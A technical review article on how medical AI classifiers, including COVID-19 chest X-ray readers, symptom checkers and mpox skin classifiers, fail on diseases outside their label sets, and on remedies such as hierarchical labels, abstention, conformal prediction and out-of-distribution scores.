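In *Deep-learning algorithms for the interpretation of chest radiographs*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier version of Lunit's program on 279 COVID-19 patients in the Korean city of Daegu. Using CT scans where available and X-rays otherwise, the researchers judged that 182 had pneumonia and 97 did not. The program had a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 88.7%, compared with 91.2% and 96.9% for the hospitals' own radiology reports. It therefore missed fewer cases of pneumonia but raised more false alarms.

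Sensitivity in Daegu was almost the same as in Augsburg, but specificity was much higher, probably because the test was easier. The Daegu patients without pneumonia had a median age of 32, against 73.5 for those with it, and more than half of those without it had no symptoms. Pneumonia is easier to rule out in young people with healthy lungs than in elderly patients who arrive at an emergency department short of breath.

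Another difference between the groups might have made the program look better than it was. Staff had used a portable X-ray machine at the bedside for 162 of the 182 patients with pneumonia but for only 28 of the other 97, so the program could have treated the look of a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia. There is no evidence that it did, but the study cannot rule it out.

The results were also weaker for the patients who had a CT scan, which can show pneumonia that an X-ray misses. In this group, the AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.849 for the radiology reports. The comparison is weak evidence, because it included only 16 patients without pneumonia and the study's text and table disagree about the program's sensitivity and specificity in this group.

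### Had the programs already seen COVID-19?

Both studies are evidence about new diseases only if Lunit had not trained the program on COVID-19 images. The version used in Daegu probably had not been trained on them. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm* (2019), published months before the outbreak, describes a detector for lung cancer, active tuberculosis, pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Jang and colleagues list the same conditions for the program they used.

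Minhong Jang (2020), writing for Lunit in *Using AI to better manage COVID-19*, says the company put a special version of its software online on 31 March 2020, during the first wave, with "enhanced sensitivity for pneumonia". The researchers in Daegu name the commercial product that Korea's drug regulator had approved, so they probably did not use the special version. Even that version kept the old labels, and Lunit announced that it would display findings related to the coronavirus as "consolidation".

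The Augsburg figures show that a findings-based program worked well during the pandemic, but they may not show how it handles a disease that is new to it. The researchers ran the program in December 2020, when hospitals already had many X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and they don't say what Lunit had trained it on. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* reports that Lunit developed version 3.1.1.0 on 146,717 X-rays from Seoul National University Hospital, but without the dates of those images, we can't tell whether they included COVID-19 patients.

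Other evidence is thin. In a preliminary test, Lunit ran its program on X-rays of six COVID-19 patients whose CT scans all showed pneumonia. The program and the radiologists both found the three cases that were clearly visible and missed the other three. As late as June 2021, Hwang, Kim and colleagues wrote in *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays* that researchers had scarcely studied how existing detection programs performed on the disease.

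### Symptom checkers in 2020

A symptom checker is a website or app that asks about symptoms and suggests a diagnosis or what to do next. A general-purpose checker from 2019 is close to a pure closed-set classifier. Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment of running a few of these old checkers on COVID-19 cases.

It would also have been hard to interpret, because general-purpose checkers were often wrong about diseases they did include. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Web-Based COVID-19 Symptom Checkers* (Munsch, Martin and colleagues, 2020) cites a test of 23 of them in which the right diagnosis was among the first 20 suggestions in only 58% of cases.

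Munsch and colleagues tested ten symptom checkers built specifically for COVID-19. In April 2020 they entered the symptoms of 50 COVID-19 patients from the medical literature and of 410 patients with other diseases. These 410 cases dated from before the outbreak, and each included at least one symptom of COVID-19.

Some checkers reported a high risk only when the patient mentioned something very specific, such as close contact with an infected person, and so they missed many cases. Others flagged almost anyone with a respiratory illness. The researchers ranked the checkers by F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged patients who really have the disease:

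F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The samples used to calculate F1 had equal numbers of COVID-19 patients and others. On such a sample, a symptom checker that flags everybody has a precision of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. When only "high risk" answers counted as positive, the checker from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention scored 0.71, hardly better than flagging everybody, and six of the ten checkers scored 0.40 or less. A simple formula that compared each patient's symptoms with the symptom frequencies published by the World Health Organization scored 0.79 and beat eight of the ten.

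Symptoma scored highest, at 0.92, and the researchers work for the company that makes it. Ada Health, which makes one of the low-scoring checkers, objected that Symptoma was a fundamentally different kind of tool. Munsch, Martin and colleagues (2021) rejected this in their *Authors' Reply*, arguing that ordinary people use Symptoma widely. The conflict of interest matters less for the finding that most other checkers did badly. However, published case reports tend to describe severe illness and may not represent the people who used these websites.

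Many of the errors put old diseases into the new category, the reverse of the usual problem with new categories. When COVID-19 is the only disease a checker can name, every other illness is outside its label set. One of the 410 patients had a lung disease with fever, cough and shortness of breath. Green sputum, a loss of appetite and a history of smoking all pointed away from COVID-19, but most checkers did not take them into account.

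National health services ran symptom checkers as well. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, a group at the University of Washington, summarises a 2021 study by Mansab and colleagues that tested four of them on simulated patients. The US checker sent 38% of the patients to seek medical care, the British one 44%, the Japanese one 77% and Singapore's 88%. Many people with mild COVID-19 can recover at home, so a low percentage is not necessarily a fault. But the US and British checkers consistently told patients with severe COVID-19 to stay at home. They did the same for patients with bacterial pneumonia or sepsis, which were well known before 2020.

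### Mpox and skin-image classifiers

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a viral disease with a rash much like that of chickenpox or measles. It spread to many countries from May 2022. Doctors in west and central Africa had known it for decades, so it was an omitted disease rather than a new one, but the effect on a classifier without an mpox category is the same.

A lack of training images explains the omission. In July 2022, Ali and Sani wrote in *Monkeypox Skin Lesion Detection Using Deep Learning Models* that no suitable collection of mpox images was available, and they put together their own.

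Mpox could fit the older categories very poorly. Researchers have widely used the ISIC 2018 collection to train skin classifiers, and its seven categories cover moles, skin cancers, other growths and blood-vessel lesions, but no infections. Nobody seems to have published a test of a skin classifier from before 2022 on mpox images, so it is apparently unknown how often a classifier trained on this collection would call an mpox rash "melanoma", or how confidently.

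Yue and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Masked Image Inpainting for Robust Detection of Mpox and Non-Mpox*, point out that classifiers built after the outbreak have the same weakness, even with an mpox category. Many choose between mpox, chickenpox, measles, normal skin and perhaps a few other conditions, but most people with a rash have something else.

To avoid this, Yue and Li trained a network on mpox images alone. Their program covers the centre of a photograph with a white rectangle, has the network fill in the gap, and compares the result with the original. The network should fill in mpox rashes well and other skin badly, so a poor match suggests some other condition. The average AUROC was 0.82 on images that included eighteen other skin diseases. Yue and Li had removed blurred photographs and ones with cluttered backgrounds, so the program might do worse on pictures that patients take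 themselves.

### Overload, wrong treatment and missed isolation

Alert overload is the best documented harm that putting a new disease in the wrong category can cause. The average number of sepsis alerts at each of the 24 US hospitals rose from about 40 to 57 a day. Staff had to handle these alerts while already short of people and equipment, and correct alerts take up nurses' time just as false ones do. Nobody measured whether the overload led anyone to ignore an important warning.

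These models could plausibly have led to wrong treatment, but there is no count of such cases. Hospitals usually respond to sepsis with fluids and antibiotics, and antibiotics don't work against a virus. Wong, Cao and colleagues warn that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so it might not suit COVID-19 even when the alerts were accurate. An alert could then bring a doctor to a patient who needed one but still prompt the wrong treatment. The label "consolidation" carries less of this risk than "bacterial pneumonia" would, because it doesn't specify which germ is responsible.

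A findings-based program looks worst when it is used to decide which patients to isolate. Jang and colleagues suggest using it to help make that decision quickly, which is appealing because laboratory diagnosis took a median of about seven hours in cases that forced emergency departments in Daegu to close temporarily. But all 279 of their patients had COVID-19, and the program flagged only 185 of them (174 of the 182 with pneumonia and 11 of the 97 without it). A hospital that isolated only the flagged patients would have left 94 infected people, about a third, among its other patients.

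In 86 of those 94 cases, the program was right that the patient didn't have pneumonia. But it would be a mistake to treat "no pneumonia" as "not infectious". Adding a COVID-19 category would not have fixed this, because only a laboratory test could have detected the infection in most of these patients.

The same danger exists with mpox. *A deep-learning algorithm to classify skin lesions from mpox virus infection* cites modelling by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control in which undetected infections and delayed isolation were key drivers of outbreaks. If a classifier labelled an mpox rash "chickenpox", a doctor might still isolate the patient, because chickenpox is also contagious. If it labelled the rash "eczema", the patient would probably go home without being told to avoid contact with others.

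## Choosing categories that leave room for the unknown

The builders of a classifier can choose categories and answers that do less harm when a disease appears that they couldn't have listed.

### Findings or causes

A label can name something visible in the image, such as "consolidation", or the cause behind it, such as "bacterial pneumonia". Labels for visible findings usually stay true when a new disease appears. Lunit's "consolidation" label was true for many COVID-19 patients, though "bacterial pneumonia" would have been false for most of them.

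Clinical findings also remain useful when doctors redraw the boundaries between diseases. A specialist can use a patient's recorded weight, blood sugar and response to insulin to judge whether the patient has type 5 diabetes, but cannot do so from the label "type 2" alone.

Separate findings also allow a different kind of score. One X-ray can show several findings, so builders usually give each its own yes-or-no output, with the score 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ)) for a logit ℓ. This score doesn't depend on the other logits. In the earlier pneumonia example, subtracting 4 from every logit left the softmax probability of viral pneumonia at 94.3%, but a separate score would fall from 99.3% to 73.1%. All the scores can also be low at once, which indicates that none of the listed findings is present. The scores may still be wrong for a new disease, because training adjusts them only on old ones.

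The main loss is that a doctor can't choose a treatment from a finding alone. A doctor who reads "consolidation" still has to find the cause before deciding on antibiotics. This loss matters less when the image shows little about the cause. The radiologists in Augsburg often couldn't recognise COVID-19 from the X-ray, so the image often wouldn't have supported a label that named the cause.

A list of findings is also fixed, so a program can miss a sign that isn't on the list. Even a program that correctly reports consolidation in a thousand COVID-19 patients does not indicate that they have a new disease. Someone would have to notice that the number of cases had jumped, or that familiar findings were appearing in an unusual combination.

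In *The poverty of diagnostic essentialism*, Rohlfsen and Parsons (2025) go further than changing the labels. They argue that AI is pushing medicine away from the belief that diseases have fixed essences and towards diagnoses based on changing patterns in data. A diagnosis would then be a provisional point in a patient's history. Their argument is philosophical, and hospitals would still need a stable set of labels to choose treatments and count cases. But a provisional diagnosis suits a new disease well. In January 2020, "pneumonia, cause not yet known" was a better entry in a COVID-19 patient's record than any of the established causes.

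### Backing off to a broader category

Builders can keep the causes as labels and add broader categories above them, which turns the list into a tree. The probability of a broad category is the sum of the probabilities of the labels under it. The program gives the narrowest answer that reaches some minimum confidence, so it gives a broader category when no single label reaches it.

Suppose the minimum is 0.80 and the classifier produces these probabilities:

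| Answer | Probability | Reaches 0.80? |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial pneumonia | 0.45 | No |
| Viral pneumonia | 0.40 | No |
| Normal | 0.10 | No |
| Tuberculosis | 0.05 | No |
| Pneumonia (bacterial or viral) | 0.85 | Yes |

The program answers "pneumonia". Without the broader category, it would have to give no answer or choose "bacterial pneumonia", which is more likely to be wrong than right.

A broad label such as "pneumonia" is also correct for a pneumonia that nobody has seen before. Broad labels could therefore help with the cases that are hardest for detectors, such as the new bird species from known genera in the tests by Lang and colleagues. A program that named only the genus would be right about such a bird even if it failed to detect that the species was new.

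However, the program backs off only if the classifier divides its confidence between the narrow labels. If the classifier gives viral pneumonia 94.3%, the program answers "viral pneumonia". Whether that is a mistake depends partly on what the label means. A virus causes COVID-19, so the label is correct if the builders meant any viral pneumonia, but misleading if doctors take it to mean influenza and the other viruses known in 2019. The builders would do well to write the definition down before such a case arises. For a new bacterial infection, the label would be wrong under either definition.

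How the tree groups diseases also matters. Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, so a builder could group it with the two pneumonias as "lung infection", which would have a probability of 0.90 here. Medical trees tend to group diseases by cause, while an image classifier confuses diseases that look alike. If a new disease looks partly like pneumonia and partly like the fluid that heart failure leaves in the lungs, the narrowest category that includes both may be "abnormal", which is true but not very useful.

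### Abstaining when the confidence is too low

A classifier can also abstain and pass the case to a person. Chow's rule, named after the computer scientist C. K. Chow, sets the minimum confidence for answering according to how harmful an error would be compared with abstaining.

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, abstaining costs c and an error costs e. If the highest probability is p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e. Abstaining is cheaper when c is less than that, which gives the rule:

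abstain if p < 1 − c/e

If the penalty is 1 for abstaining, to account for a radiologist's time, and 5 for an error, the confidence limit for answering is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. Answering "bacterial pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.45 would bring an average penalty of 0.55 × 5 = 2.75, which is more than 1, so the program should abstain. The reward task that Kang and colleagues set up has the same limit, because declining scores 1 less than a correct answer and an error scores 5 less.

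A classifier can combine the rule with a hierarchy. Suppose the answer "pneumonia" always carries a loss of 0.2 because the doctor still has to find the cause. If the probability of pneumonia is 0.85, the expected loss of that answer is 0.2 + 0.15 × 5 = 0.95, which is slightly less than the loss from abstaining.

Chow's rule would not have made the program abstain in the 94.3% case. With the penalties unchanged, answering has an expected penalty of about 0.29, less than the penalty for abstaining, so the program answers "viral pneumonia". It would abstain only if the penalty for an error were more than 17 times the penalty for abstaining, and it would then also abstain on every ordinary case with the same confidence or less.

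The rule minimises the expected loss as long as the probabilities are right, and for a new disease they aren't. If half the patients with X-rays like this one have the new disease, the 94.3% should be about 47%, so the expected loss from answering is about 2.6 and abstaining would be much better. But the program can't detect this. Chow's rule therefore catches a new disease only when the classifier happens not to give any of the old diseases a high probability.

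Abstention is still useful for difficult cases of known diseases, and it requires no change to the network. But if an epidemic leaves doctors with less time for each patient, each abstention becomes a greater burden on them. Under the rule, the program should then abstain less often, just when its answers have become less reliable.

### An "anything else" class

Builders can train a network to recognise "anything else" by adding an extra category and filling it with examples of things outside the main list. Without examples, the extra category is useless, as the first section explained.

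Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 images of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for unknown objects. They then showed it the remaining categories. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but it did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

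They measured similarity with BERT, a language model, which presumably compared the names of the categories and not the pictures. That is a rough measure, especially for a word like "mouse", which is close to "keyboard" because it also names a computer device. The basic result is still easy to believe. The network was not trained to separate porcupines from similar animals it had never seen, so it would probably label a hamster a porcupine before it labeled it a skyscraper.

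Li and colleagues call an extra class the most natural repair for a classifier that has to detect unfamiliar inputs. But they say it works only if the examples in it have something in common and are representative of the inputs the model will later receive. An "anything else" class made of blank images and X-rays of hands would teach a chest classifier to detect those, but the classifier would still assign a new pneumonia to one of its original categories.

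*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study, had better results with a more suitable extra class. It used photographs of 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. The study treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as known and the other 199 as outliers. It then divided the outlier conditions into three groups with no overlap: 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. The test therefore measured whether the network could recognise that a condition it had never seen was outside the main list.

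The network had 94 outputs, including a separate one for each of the 68 rare conditions instead of a single class for all of them. The novelty score was the sum of the probabilities of the 68 rare conditions. An unfamiliar rash may not match any one of them well, but if the network assigns 10% to each of six, the score is still 60%. This is the same sum as in a hierarchy, with "rare condition" as the broad category.

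They also changed what the network was trained to minimise:

L = L_fine + λ × L_coarse

L_fine is the usual penalty for giving the correct condition a low probability. L_coarse is a penalty for giving the correct group, common or rare, a low total probability, and λ sets its weight. The table compares versions that started from the same pre-trained network.

| Training method | AUROC for unseen rare conditions | Accuracy on common conditions |
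|---|---|---|
| Common conditions only, using the highest probability | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| One class for all rare conditions | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 separate classes, λ = 0 | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 separate classes, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| 68 separate classes, λ = 1 | 0.713 | 50.5% |

A single extra class helped, and separate classes helped more. A large λ ruined the result, because training put too much weight on separating common from rare conditions and the network stopped learning to tell the common ones apart. Combining five networks with different pre-training raised the AUROC to 0.830. Even then, a common condition would be scored as more novel than an unseen rare one in about 17% of comparisons.

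With three other kinds of pre-training, replacing the single extra class with 68 separate ones (at λ = 0.1) also improved detection, but it lowered accuracy on the common conditions by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points.

Variety in the extra classes seems to matter. The AUROC rose from 0.731 with 17 rare conditions in training to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with 68. Guha Roy and colleagues think that more conditions might improve it further, but the last step added only 0.007, which is less than the variation between training runs. The number of cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so it isn't clear whether the added conditions or the added cases made the difference.

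The two studies are compatible, because the rare conditions in training were skin diseases photographed in the same clinics as those in the test, which made them representative in the way Li and colleagues require. A new skin infection might well resemble some of them. For chest X-rays, builders could do the equivalent by keeping the rare lung diseases they usually drop and training on each as its own extra class. This seems well worth trying, but a new disease may resemble a common one more than any of the rare ones, as COVID-19 resembles other viral pneumonias.

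### Sets of labels

A classifier can also return several labels at once. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how many to include so that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any trained classifier. A common version goes as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, say 99 of them. These are the calibration cases.
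2. For each one, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new patient, include every label whose score would be 0.65 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.35.

With the probabilities from the hierarchy example, the set would be "bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia".

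The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the score of the patient's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it falls within the limit, so the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This share is called the coverage. The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information. It holds even for a poor classifier, although the sets will then be large.

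The 90% is an average, so coverage can be much lower for some patients. If 95% of patients have common diseases and the sets contain the right label for 92% of them, overall coverage is 90% even if the sets contain the right label for only 52% of the other patients. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports an ImageNet category with coverage of only 65.8%. A separate limit for each class would help, but setting one requires calibration cases from that class, which rare classes often lack. The paper's method estimates the missing limits from the network's weights, which raised that category's coverage to 75.0%. The method can't help with a new disease, because the network has no weights for it.

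The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of calibration cases, so a hospital that draws an unlucky set can get poor coverage from then on (*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, 2025).

The guarantee fails for every patient with a new disease, because their correct label isn't a candidate and no set can contain it. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), for example, sorts patients into Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism and healthy controls. Even a set with all three labels, the most uncertain result possible, excludes every other disease. The sets don't necessarily grow when a new disease arrives, either. In the 94.3% case, the limit of 0.35 would give a set containing only "viral pneumonia", which a doctor would normally read as certainty.

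Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, worked out how much coverage is lost. Let r be the probability that the next case has a label that isn't in the data, and let 1 − α be the target coverage. The actual coverage is at least 1 − α − r and at most 1 − r. If 20% of patients have the new disease and the target is 90%, coverage is between 70% and 80%. If half of patients have the disease, coverage can't exceed 50%.

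A classifier can leave room for new kinds by returning a set of labels that may be empty. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, developed a method that returns no label when an input doesn't fit any known class, and treats the input as an outlier. How well this works depends heavily on how the method measures fit. Softmax probabilities would be a bad measure with few classes, because they must sum to one. With three classes and a minimum probability of 0.35 for including a label, the set would be empty only if all three probabilities were almost equal.

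Xie and colleagues instead add a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. To decide when to include it, they build on the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next animal in a survey will belong to a new species. The estimate is the share of animals observed so far whose species has appeared exactly once. If 30 of 1,000 patients have a diagnosis that nobody else in the data has, the chance that the next patient has a new diagnosis is about 3%.

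Their method turns this idea into two statistical tests, one for whether the new case could have an unseen label and one for whether it could have a seen label. It leaves the joker out if there is enough evidence that the label isn't new, and returns only the joker if there is enough evidence that it is. Otherwise it returns the joker along with the likely old labels. A refined version also uses the new case's features, so that the joker appears more often for cases that resemble those with one-off labels. The method divides the permitted error of 10% among the two tests and the ordinary conformal set, which restores the overall guarantee but makes the sets somewhat larger.

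In a test on photographs of celebrities, many of whom were missing from the labelled data, the method kept its target coverage of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of that target when there were few labelled photographs.

This solves the problem for labels that are rare but have always existed. It is much weaker for a disease that has just emerged, because the guarantee still requires exchangeable cases, and patients from 2020 were not exchangeable with patients from 2019. A typical medical training set makes things worse. If its builders dropped every rare disease, no diagnosis occurs exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new one is close to zero. With 1,000 such cases, the test would almost never include the joker. The method therefore needs recent cases and an archive that retains rare diagnoses.

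Once doctors have identified the new disease, adding it to the list can also change conformal prediction's decisions about the old labels. Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *Coverage Hides Churn*, studied classifiers that compare an image with a text description of each label, so adding a label doesn't require retraining. The usual scores compare each label with an average over the whole list, and a longer list changes that average. When Sharma and Tapadiya added new labels and recalibrated, at least one decision about an old label changed on 53% to 90% of new images, depending on the dataset and model.

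Suppose a hospital isolates every patient whose set includes tuberculosis. After it adds COVID-19 to the list of possible labels, "tuberculosis" could disappear from the set of a patient whose X-ray would have triggered isolation the day before. Checking coverage might not reveal the change, because coverage depends only on whether the correct label is in the set. In one group of tests without recalibration, coverage of the old classes moved by at most one percentage point, while old decisions changed on 60% to 67% of the images.

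Sharma and Tapadiya prevent this by scoring each label against the list that existed when that label was added. The old decisions then stay the same, including any mistakes, but the sets are somewhat larger than after full recalibration. On blurred photographs of 101 kinds of food, they averaged 12.15 labels instead of 11.03. None of the tests used medical images. The method also needs labelled examples of every new class, 20 in most of the tests, so a hospital could use it only after doctors had confirmed the first cases.

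## Scoring inputs for unfamiliarity

A novelty score can flag an X-ray as unfamiliar even when the classifier gives it a confident diagnosis. Builders can usually add one without changing the classifier's categories, because the score uses numbers the network already computes. Most research starts from the four scores below. In the formulas, p stands for the softmax probabilities, ℓ for the logits and z for the features.

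| Score | Formula | What the builders must store | Extra work per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 1 − (largest p_k) | Nothing | Almost none |
| Energy | −log(exp(ℓ₁) + ... + exp(ℓ_K)) | Nothing | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Smallest value, over all classes k, of √((z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)) | The average features μ_k of each class and a matrix Σ of how features vary | One distance per class |
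| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance from z to the k-th closest training example | The features of every training example | A search through the training set |

Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it accepts, or doesn't flag, 95% of known inputs. They then report the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. Accepting an unfamiliar input is a miss, so a lower share is better.

### Scores from the logits

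The highest softmax probability is the simplest score, and Li and colleagues still call it highly competitive. But it gives the same score to both X-rays in the earlier pneumonia example, where one has logits of 0.5, 2 and 5 and the other's logits are each 4 lower.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that can separate the two inputs. The score, called energy, is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. For the original logits, the exponentials add up to 157.45, so the energy is −5.06. After the subtraction, they add up to 2.88 and the energy rises to −1.06, which marks that input as the less familiar one.

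The two scores are related by a simple formula:

log(highest probability) = energy + highest logit

For the original X-ray the sum is −5.06 + 5 = −0.06, and for the other it is −1.06 + 1 = −0.06. The two energies differ, but adding the highest logit cancels the difference. Liu and colleagues give an example with real images. A network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 categories gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

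On six outside image collections, the energy score reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six collections. The energy score therefore helped mainly near the threshold that Liu and colleagues chose, which may not be the one a hospital needs.

Liu and colleagues also say that energy is theoretically aligned with how probable an input is, which seems too strong. As Dietterich and Guyer pointed out, the training loss doesn't change when the same constant is added to all the logits, so a network could add a different constant for every X-ray. That would make the energies meaningless without increasing the loss. Energy works because trained networks happen to produce weaker logits for unfamiliar inputs, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, but they aren't guaranteed to.

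Any score based on logits also leaves out most of what the network has computed. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) traces some failures of the energy score to the null space of the final layer, the set of changes to the features that leave every logit the same. In a network with 512 features and ten classes, the logits respond to changes in at most ten independent directions. A new disease that changes the features only in the other 502 directions has no effect on the softmax or energy score.

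### Scores from the features

Distance scores use the features directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis distance as a novelty score for neural networks. It works as follows:

1. Run all the labelled training images through the network and record their features.
2. Average the features within each class. This gives the class means μ_k.
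3. Measure how much each feature varies around its class mean, and how the features vary together. This gives the covariance matrix Σ, which all the classes share.
4. For a new image, compute the distance to each class mean, using Σ to adjust for how much the features normally vary. The smallest distance is the score.

If the features vary independently, the adjustment just divides each difference by that feature's usual spread. A difference of 3 in a feature with a spread of 1 then counts as much as a difference of 30 in a feature with a spread of 10.

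The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues describes a more flexible version with a separate covariance matrix for each class. But with 512 features, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred X-rays of one disease. With a single shared matrix, X-rays of common diseases help estimate the covariance used for rare ones.

Published results for this method often include extra steps, so a team that uses only the distance formula shouldn't expect to match the best figures. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The distance alone detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for softmax. Detection rose to 96.4% when they also adjusted the pixels of each test image slightly and combined distances from several layers of the network.

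The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its mean. Suppose half the patients in a class have features near (−3, 0) and the other half near (3, 0), perhaps because some are children and some are adults. The class mean is then (0, 0), where there are no patients, and a new disease with features near that point would look typical of the class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the features of each class in a network and found that they did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes.

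One method scores an input's unfamiliarity by its distance from actual training examples. It scales each image's feature vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and then finds the distance from the new image to the k-th closest training image. With k = 50, the value used for CIFAR-10, a single odd training image can't make a strange input look familiar.

Storing 512 features for each of 50,000 training images takes 25.6 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes, while the class means and shared matrix for ten classes need about one megabyte. Speed is less of a problem, since Sun and colleagues say that modern search software takes milliseconds even with billions of images. But a hospital would have to keep data derived from every patient in the training set.

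They compared all four scores on the same CIFAR-10 network, using five outside collections:

| Score | Unfamiliar images accepted, average | Best collection | Worst collection | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 57.7% | 45.2% | 66.5% | 0.909 |
| Energy | 38.0% | 10.2% | 55.2% | 0.931 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 6.0% | 83.5% | 0.865 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 29.2% | 18.5% | 47.8% | 0.946 |

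The nearest-neighbour score had the best average, but variation in performance between collections matters more to anyone who can't choose which images will arrive. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four scores on three collections and the worst on the other two, and nobody could have known where it would do well without seeing the unfamiliar images.

Most of these collections also look very different from CIFAR-10. When Sun and colleagues trained another network with a method that pulls images of the same class closer together, the nearest-neighbour score accepted only 11.1% of the images from the five collections, but 38.8% of the images from CIFAR-100, which are much more similar to the known classes.

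### A two-feature example

Suppose a network computes two features for each patient and uses them to distinguish two equally common diseases, A and B. Patients with A are centred at (0, 0) and patients with B at (4, 0), both with a spread of 1 in every direction. The best possible classifier draws the boundary halfway between them, for example by giving A the logit 4 − 2x and B the logit 2x − 4, where x is the first feature.

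| Patient | Features | Highest probability | Energy | Distance to nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case of disease B | (4, 0) | 99.97% | −4.00 | 0 |
| Ambiguous known case | (2, 0) | 50% | −0.69 | 2 |
| New kind, far to the right | (9, 0) | Nearly 100% | −14.00 | 5 |
| New kind, far above | (2, 6) | 50% | −0.69 | 6.3 |
| New kind, close to B | (4.5, 0) | 99.995% | −5.00 | 0.5 |

Softmax gives the patient at (9, 0) near-certain confidence because that patient is so far on B's side of the boundary. The energy score also fails, rating this patient as much more familiar than a typical case of B. The distance score easily identifies the patient as unfamiliar, because about 95% of known patients lie within 2.4 of their class mean and only about one in 270,000 lies 5 or more away.

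A softmax detector could flag the patient at (2, 6), who gets a confidence of 50%, but only by luck, because the second feature has no effect on the logits. A patient at (2, 0) with a known disease that is hard to identify gets the same confidence and energy. A patient with a new disease at (4, 6) would get 99.97%, the same as a typical case of B, despite being 6 away from B's mean.

No threshold helps with the patient at (4.5, 0). The classifier's confidence is higher than for a typical case of B, and about 88% of known patients lie further from their own class mean. A nearest-neighbour score would also miss this patient, because many training examples lie nearby. The only remedy is to add another feature in which the new disease differs from B.

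The example also shows that dividing by length can discard useful information. The points (4, 0) and (9, 0) lie in the same direction, so the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues would treat them as identical. They found that dividing by length improved detection in practice, presumably because direction carries much more information with hundreds of features than with two.

### Outlier exposure

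Builders can also train the network to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a large collection of unrelated examples, called outliers, to the training data. They trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the old classes when it receives an outlier. Unlike the "anything else" class in the previous section, this method adds no output to the network.

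The network minimises:

L = L_known + α × L_outlier

L_known is the usual penalty on known examples. L_outlier is the average of −log p_k over all K classes, and α sets its weight. With three classes, L_outlier is lowest, at 1.10, when each class gets a probability of one third. For an outlier given the probabilities from the pneumonia example, including 94.3% for viral pneumonia, L_outlier would be 2.56.

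Hendrycks and colleagues found that training a network on example outliers significantly improved its detection of outliers in both images and text, including kinds that were not in the training. Hein and colleagues tried similar training with random noise, which corrected the network's overconfidence on noise but not on CIFAR-100. Real images seem to be much better training material because they contain shapes and textures that new kinds might share.

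Liu and colleagues adapted the method to energy, penalising the network when a known image had a high energy or an outlier had a low one. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure and 33% for energy without outliers. Their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge, varied collection from the web. They removed images also in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the rest probably included many that resembled the test images, whereas a hospital has no comparable collection for diseases that don't exist yet.

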